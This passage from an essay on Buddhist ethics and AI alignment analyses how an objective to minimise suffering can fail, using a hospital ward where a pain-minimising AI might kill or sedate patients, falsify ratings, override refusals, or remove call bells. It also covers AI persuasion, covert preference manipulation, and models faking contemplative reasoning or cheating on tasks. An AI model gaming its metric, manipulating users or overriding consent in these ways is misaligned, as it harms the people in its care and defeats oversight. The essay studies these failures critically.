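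The Kālāma Sutta is the best-known text in favor of letting people judge for themselves. In Access to Insight's *Kalama Sutta*, the people of the town of Kesaputta complain to the Buddha that every visiting teacher praises his own doctrine and disparages the others. The Buddha tells them not to rely on scripture, tradition, inference or the thought that someone is their teacher. He says they should abandon qualities when they know for themselves that these lead to harm. He then asks whether greed is good or bad for a person, and they answer that it is harmful.

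An assistant could follow his example by asking the surgeon to notice how she feels the next time she looks up her classmate. If the assistant secretly made her lose interest, she would learn nothing about craving. She also shouldn't accept the teaching just because the assistant is usually right.

Thanissaro, who translated the discourse, warns against reading it as permission to follow one's own preferences. Readers still have to test a belief by its results and check their conclusions with wise people. Evans (2007), in *Doubting the Kālāma-Sutta*, goes further and disputes the discourse's reputation as a charter of free inquiry. The townspeople ask *who* is telling the truth, not how to find out what is true, and at the end they commit themselves to the Buddha. If Evans is right, the discourse is partly about choosing a teacher, which makes it a weaker defense of independence. It also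 points to another danger, that the surgeon might let the assistant judge for her.

Other texts give a compassionate person more freedom to interfere. In verse 5.84 of his guide to the bodhisattva's way of life, Śāntideva gives a general permission to break rules out of compassion, which could extend to changing what someone wants. Asaṅga considers it a fault for a bodhisattva to avoid harsh methods merely to spare people unhappiness when those methods would benefit them. He would also permit a lie to save someone from death or serious harm.

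Verse 8.105 seems to allow even more. In one translation in Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 8.105*, Śāntideva writes that if one individual's suffering can end the suffering of many, a person with sympathy for herself and others should foster that individual's suffering. A hospital's AI might conclude from this that it should make the surgeon miserable until she stopped competing, if forty colleagues would then suffer less.

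Several traditional commentators instead read the verse as Śāntideva's reply to the objection that people who want to end suffering shouldn't cultivate compassion, because it is painful. On their reading, he answers that a compassionate person's own pain is worth accepting because it helps her relieve far more pain in others. Kunzang Palden compares accepting this pain to wounding the body to cure a disease.

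Śāntideva's example in the next verse supports this reading. Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 8.106* includes the story of Supuṣpacandra, a monk who goes to teach near a king's palace although he knows that the king will have him killed. According to some commentators, he also knows that the king will go to hell for it, so he accepts that someone else will suffer terribly too. But he doesn't force the king to kill him, whereas an AI that deliberately made the surgeon miserable would itself be imposing the suffering, on someone who hadn't volunteered.

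The permissions in Śāntideva and Asaṅga are also meant for advanced practitioners, and nobody has a reliable way to show that an AI has the compassion and judgment they require. Buddhist rulers have usually been more cautious than these verses might suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that they have mostly not banned animal slaughter, even when they thought it immoral, and that forcing Buddhist values on people is in many ways contrary to the spirit of the religion. An AI therefore has much better support for offering the surgeon a teaching than for changing her without her consent.

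### How far can an AI change people's minds?

An AI can already change people's minds by talking to them. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. This is the reverse of what happened to Bob, and most people would probably welcome it.

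The same ability can serve other purposes. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training the models for persuasion made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so a developer who rewarded an assistant for talking people out of their cravings might also teach it to mislead them.

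Changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily remove a craving. The surgeon could come to agree that rank is unimportant and still look up her classmate at midnight. There is less evidence on whether AI can change what people want and enjoy. The flattering chatbot that Ibrahim and colleagues tested made time with other people slightly less satisfying, but this was a side effect, so we can't infer how much a system could change what people enjoy if that were its goal.

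Developers' published rules already address some of this. In the January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, while respecting her autonomy and avoiding paternalism. It accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection, and treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its models to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users, including through psychological manipulation or concealing relevant facts.

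Anthropic's point about disclosure is close to the test based on Colburn's account. Both companies' rules would let the assistant tell the surgeon how often she looks up her classmate, and would count against secretly rearranging her evenings. What she would endorse on reflection is a less definite standard, since someone still has to decide what that would be. These rules describe how the models should behave, but a model trained to lower a craving score might learn to break them.

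### Giving people what they want

The Buddhist philosopher Peter Hershock thinks technology is already shaping people's preferences. If so, leaving those preferences alone isn't a neutral choice. In *A Buddhist Perspective on AI* (2025), he describes AI as a "wish-fulfilling mirror" that amplifies human values and the conflicts between them. Companies that profit from attention have a reason to reinforce craving and to replace each desire quickly with another. Making AI give users what they want would therefore not be enough to reduce craving.

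The surgeon's news feed may show her classmate's latest prize first because she always clicks on such stories. An assistant that simply obeyed her would find these stories faster. Hershock argues that people who can't direct their own attention can't freely form intentions either, and that choice then no longer differs from compulsion. If so, her repeated requests for the stories are weak evidence that she has chosen to care about them.

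If an AI secretly steered her the other way, she would still not be directing her own attention, and the next company to control her feed could steer her back. Hershock wants technology to support people's own practices instead of replacing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar view, that attention is something people practice well or badly, so protecting them from manipulative technology is only part of the task.

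The assistant could therefore show the surgeon why the story is at the top of her feed and ask whether she wants it there. She might say yes, read it and go on longing for the post. If the assistant accepted her answer, it would leave in place some craving that it could have removed.

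## Can the goal be restated so that it fails less badly?

Restating the goal can prevent some failures, but no restatement prevents them all. Some proposals change how firmly a system holds the goal, while others limit what it may do or narrow what counts as suffering. A hospital ward is a good example for comparing them, since relieving pain is a large part of what people there want.

Suppose an AI manages pain care on a ward with four patients. It sets doses, and its objective is to make the total of their pain ratings as low as possible:

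- A man dying of bone cancer rates his pain at 9 out of 10 and begs for relief.
- A woman with a new knee rates hers at 5, and she has to do painful exercises if she wants to walk properly again.
- A monk with broken ribs is at 6 and refuses morphine because he wants a clear mind.
- A woman with severe dementia grips the bed rail and can't say what hurts. She gives no rating, so the system counts her as 0.

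The total is 20. The system could bring it to 0 by heavily sedating the first three patients, or by killing them.

### Holding the goal lightly

In *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a later version of the paper with the care equation, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues trace most fears about AI to a system getting stuck on a goal. They compare such a system to a climber so set on reaching the summit of Everest that he steps over an injured person.

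Their remedy comes from emptiness, the teaching that nothing has a fixed essence. They think this is almost obvious in the case of an AI, because its goals and beliefs are approximations produced by programming and training. A system that understood this would treat its goals as provisional. Laukkonen and colleagues express the idea with a precision parameter, $\alpha$:

$$F = \int q(s)\,\log\frac{q(s)}{p(o\mid s)\,p(s)^{\alpha}}\,ds$$

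Here $s$ is the state of the world, $o$ is what the system observes, and $q(s)$ is its current belief about $s$. The prior, $p(s)$, contains what it expected beforehand, which in active inference includes its goals. The free energy $F$ is lowest when

$$q(s) \propto p(o\mid s)\,p(s)^{\alpha}$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, the system combines its prior with the observation in the usual way. As $\alpha$ falls, the prior has less influence, and at 0 it has none.

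The care robot described earlier expected a patient's comfort to be 8, got a report of 3 and estimated 5.5. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.25 makes the robot give more weight to her report, which brings its estimate down to 4.0. But the 8 was also its goal, so lowering $\alpha$ gives it less reason to help her. The amount by which it can reduce free energy by making her comfortable falls from 6.25 to 2.5.

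The care equation offers a better way to make the robot respond to her. Raising the precision of her distress signals, as in the earlier example, gives the same estimate but *increases* the saving to 10.

Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish priors that represent goals from priors that represent beliefs, so a designer could use separate parameters to set how firmly the system holds different priors. The system could then hold its beliefs and most of its goals lightly and its care for others firmly. That would protect the care, but reducing suffering would again be a goal the system never loosened.

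Lowering $\alpha$ also doesn't change which outcome the system ranks highest. Raising all the prior probabilities to the same positive power keeps them in the same order, so a system that prefers an empty ward to a well-run one will still prefer it, only less strongly. This helps if something else counts against the empty ward, such as a nurse's objection. If nothing does, the system may act on its weak preference just as it would on a strong one.

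Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest letting the system learn how firmly to hold its priors:

$$p(s) = \int p(s\mid\lambda)\,h(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the precision of the prior, and $h(\lambda)$ is the probability the system assigns to each level of precision. A system whose expectations often fail would learn to hold them less firmly. This is sensible for a weather forecast, but a robot that expects patients to be comfortable will be wrong most often on the wards where people suffer most, and it could learn to expect less comfort for patients there.

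### Compassion with wisdom

Laukkonen and colleagues combine insight into emptiness with compassion. They warn against both "dumb compassion", the urge to help without insight, and "cold wisdom", which understands emptiness but doesn't lead to compassionate action. Buddhists compare wisdom and compassion to the two wings of a bird, which needs both to fly.

A compassionate but unwise system might give the woman with the new knee so much medication that she skipped her exercises. She would be grateful at first, but later have trouble climbing stairs. A wise but uncaring system might tell the dying man that all pain is impermanent, which is true but wouldn't help him.

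The warning describes two mistakes well, but it doesn't tell a designer how to avoid them. The Everest story has a similar limit, because its climber fails by ignoring suffering. A system that minimized suffering would stop for the injured person at once, but what it did next might be dangerous.

Laukkonen and colleagues also want the system to stop treating itself as fundamentally separate from others, so that it responds to their suffering as if it were its own. This would give it a reason to help the monk. But people don't need permission to take a painkiller for their own ribs, and a system that took the idea too literally might not ask the monk's permission to treat his. Laukkonen and colleagues say that a system could see the boundary between self and other as constructed and still tell one body from another. It would need to make that distinction because asking for consent requires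 recognizing the monk as someone else.

### What the tests measured

To see whether these ideas improve a model's behavior, Laukkonen and colleagues put them into prompts. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful prompts on subjects such as violent crime, defamation and self-harm. The model answered each request in seven conditions, and GPT-4o also graded the answers from 0 to 100:

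| Text added to the request | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 59.4 |
| Emptiness | 64.7 |
| Questions about its own assumptions and possible harms | 68.9 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 |
| Non-duality (no firm line between self and others) | 71.3 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 |
| All four principles | 74.7 |

The combined prompt raised the average by 15.3 points, or 0.96 standard deviations, which usually counts as a large effect. Emptiness on its own made the smallest difference, which was not statistically significant.

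The grading favored the prompts because depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance made up 40% of the score, and the combined prompt asked for compassion and reflection. A rise of about 38 points on those three criteria would produce the whole improvement, even if the answers were no less harmful. But the prompts sometimes changed the substance of the answers too. When asked for the easiest way to attack someone's moral character, the model with no added text explained how, with a caution, while the model with the combined prompt suggested respectful dialogue instead.

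It is also unclear how much the Buddhist content mattered. The baseline had no added text, and a set of mostly secular questions about assumptions and harms did better than the emptiness prompt.

The second experiment used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, played 50 games of ten rounds in each condition. Without a contemplative prompt, it cooperated fully only with an opponent that always cooperated. Most of the contemplative prompts made it cooperate much more, especially those about boundless care and non-duality. Laukkonen and colleagues report an effect of more than 7 standard deviations, which is probably so large because one model's behavior varies little when it gets the same prompt 50 times.

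They also found that most prompts raised the two players' joint score, and concluded that the model had become more cooperative without becoming naive. The joint score is weak evidence for that. With the usual payoffs, two players who betray each other get 1 point each. If one starts cooperating while the other keeps betraying, the joint score rises from 2 to 5, but the betrayer gets all 5. A hospital would not want its AI to cooperate like this with a dishonest drug supplier.

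A plain instruction to be altruistic would have been a useful comparison. *The machine psychology of cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025) studied prompts for altruism, cooperation, competitiveness and selfishness in GPT models playing economic games, including this one.

These results provide very little evidence about strong optimization. Refusing a harmful request is worthwhile, but neither experiment gave a model a measure of suffering to minimize, time to search for ways of lowering it, or training that rewarded success. A more relevant test would train two models to lower patients' distress ratings, only one with the contemplative prompts, and compare how often they flattered patients or tampered with the ratings. Earlier experiments give some reason to doubt that the prompts would prevent such behavior, since telling models not to cheat on programming tasks only delayed and reduced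 the cheating.

Laukkonen and colleagues call their experiments pilots and hope to move from prompts to training. *Emptiness and Emerging AI* reports Laukkonen's description of contemplative practice as a sort of "alignment algorithm" that people have been running for thousands of years. Adding a paragraph to a request is a much smaller intervention than years of practice. One proposal is to reward a model when its written reasoning shows mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and care. The researchers accept that rewards that capture these qualities would be hard to design. A model could learn to write about letting go of its goals while pursuing them as hard as before.

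### Firm limits

A limit rules out certain acts, however much they would lower the total. If the ward's system may not kill or deceive anyone, it can't reach 0 by killing three patients, and it can't falsify their ratings or lie to them about their treatment. Each rule has to be a limit rather than a penalty, because if a lie adds a penalty of 5 points but reduces suffering by 6, a system that minimizes the sum will lie.

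Laukkonen and colleagues are wary of relying on rules. They argue that a highly capable system may find cases the rules' writers missed, and that rigid moral principles can do damage in new situations. Their sample clauses for an AI's constitution include an instruction to treat "all constitutional directives as contextually sensitive guidelines rather than fixed imperatives". Another clause makes relieving suffering the basis for interpreting the others.

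Together, these clauses could undo a rule against killing. The system would interpret the rule in light of the dying man's pain, and might decide that his case was an exception. A designer who wanted both emptiness and safety would have to prevent the system from revising a few rules. This has precedent in Buddhism, where monks who teach emptiness also take vows.

The objection that rules have gaps is still a good one. A ban on killing doesn't stop the system from sedating the woman with the new knee, and a ban on anything that *might* shorten a life could forbid the strong drugs the dying man needs.

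One partial solution is to give the system no credit for pain that a patient avoids by dying. Suppose the man would live ten more days, with pain of 9 a day if nobody treated him, a total of 90. Good treatment would reduce this to 3 a day, or 30. Under the original objective, killing him today scores 0, which is the lowest and therefore best score. If the hospital counts each day he loses as 9, killing him scores 90 and treatment has the better score. The system could still use a drug that might shorten his life by two days, because even if it did, the score would be 42, well below the 90 for no treatment. Someone other than the system would have to estimate how long he had left and how much pain he would be in, or the system could improve its score by changing the estimates.

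### A narrower target

The hospital could instead have the system relieve only severe, unwanted suffering that people ask it to relieve. It would then treat the dying man's pain and leave the monk alone. Outside the hospital, it would have no reason to intervene with the cheerful violinist or a bus driver having a quiet Tuesday.

This version leaves out most of the Buddhist account of dukkha. Few people ask for relief from conditioned suffering, and someone who enjoys her cravings won't ask to lose them. But it avoids most of the problem of measuring suffering, because a person who begs for help with severe pain has usually made it clear that she is suffering.

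The wording of the objective matters a great deal. A system that has to *answer each request* is finished when the man is comfortable, but one that has to *minimize the number of unanswered requests* has a reason to discourage people from asking. The easiest way for it to lower that number is to remove some of the call bells.

Even the better wording doesn't rule out killing the man, because his death would end the pain he asked to have relieved. It also excludes anyone who can't ask, including babies, animals and the woman with dementia. A nurse who sees how the woman grips the rail could ask on her behalf. This would help, but whoever speaks for her could also ask for her to be sedated because she is noisy at night.

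### Supporting practice

The system could follow the Buddha's answer to Moggallāna and only show people the way. If the monk wanted a breathing exercise, it would teach him one, answer his questions and let him decide whether to use it. Because its goal would not depend on his pain rating, it would gain nothing by falsifying the rating, drugging him or rewiring his brain.

To preserve this advantage, the hospital would have to judge the teaching by whether it was honest and clear, not by how much less the patient craved afterward or how often he practiced. Otherwise the system would again have a reason to pressure him. The hospital could still study whether the teaching worked, as long as it didn't reward the system for the results. But the people reviewing the lessons could misjudge them, and a system trained on their approval might learn to sound wise rather than to teach honestly and clearly.

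This repair suits craving and the second arrow better than the first arrow. The exercise might make pain less unpleasant for some patients, but it would be cruel to offer a man with bone cancer nothing else. He needs drugs, and he may be in too much pain to follow the instructions.

### Stopping at good enough

A system can also aim for a good enough result instead of the best possible one, which the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing". The experiments with reward models give this approach some support, because answers improved at first and got worse only as optimization continued.

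Suppose the ward's target is a total of 15 or less. Treating the dying man until his pain falls from 9 to 3 brings the total to 14, so the system can stop without sedating anyone else. But killing him would bring the total to 11, which also meets the target. Satisficing no longer favors killing him over treating him, but it still permits it. The designers would have to add a way to choose among plans that meet the target, such as picking the one closest to what a good doctor would ordinarily do.

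Making suffering one concern among several helps more. The system could also value patients' survival, their recovery and their own decisions. But if it added these together, a large enough reduction in pain could still outweigh the monk's refusal. Requiring a plan to meet a minimum standard for each concern prevents this. For example, a plan might have to keep every patient alive, allow them to recover, respect their decisions and keep their pain at 4 or below. If a patient died, they would have no pain, but the plan would fail the survival requirement.

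These requirements can conflict. The monk's pain is at 6, and suppose that only morphine would bring it down to 4. No plan could then both meet the pain requirement and respect his refusal, so the designers have to decide in advance which takes priority. On this ward it should probably be his refusal, since he understands what he is refusing and can change his mind tomorrow.

### The repairs on one ward

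The table shows what the system might do if the hospital adopted only one repair. It assumes that the hospital doesn't change how it measures pain, and that the system would relieve as much of it as the repair allows:

| Repair | Could it kill the dying man? | Could it sedate the woman with the new knee? | Could it overrule the monk? | Could it overlook the woman with dementia? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
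| Hold the goal lightly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Join compassion to wisdom | Depends on its judgment | Depends on its judgment | Depends on its judgment | Depends on its judgment |
| Forbid killing and deception | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relieve only severe pain on request | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Support practice and leave the result | No | No | No | Yes |
| Make every concern good enough | No | No | Only if the pain limit comes first | Yes |

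Supporting practice looks like the safest choice only because the table doesn't show who gets relief. It would still leave the dying man at or near 9.

Combining repairs works better. If the hospital forbids killing and deception and has the system relieve severe pain on request, the man gets his drugs, the woman with the new knee does her exercises and the monk keeps his clear mind. The system can also offer all three help with practice. The total would fall only from 20 to about 14, which is a poor score by the original objective.

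The woman with dementia is the hardest to protect with a rule, because the system has no rating or request from her. A wise carer would notice her hand on the rail, but wisdom is the repair that designers least know how to specify. Until they know more, the hospital should have a nurse check on her and record what the nurse sees, even though this will raise the total.
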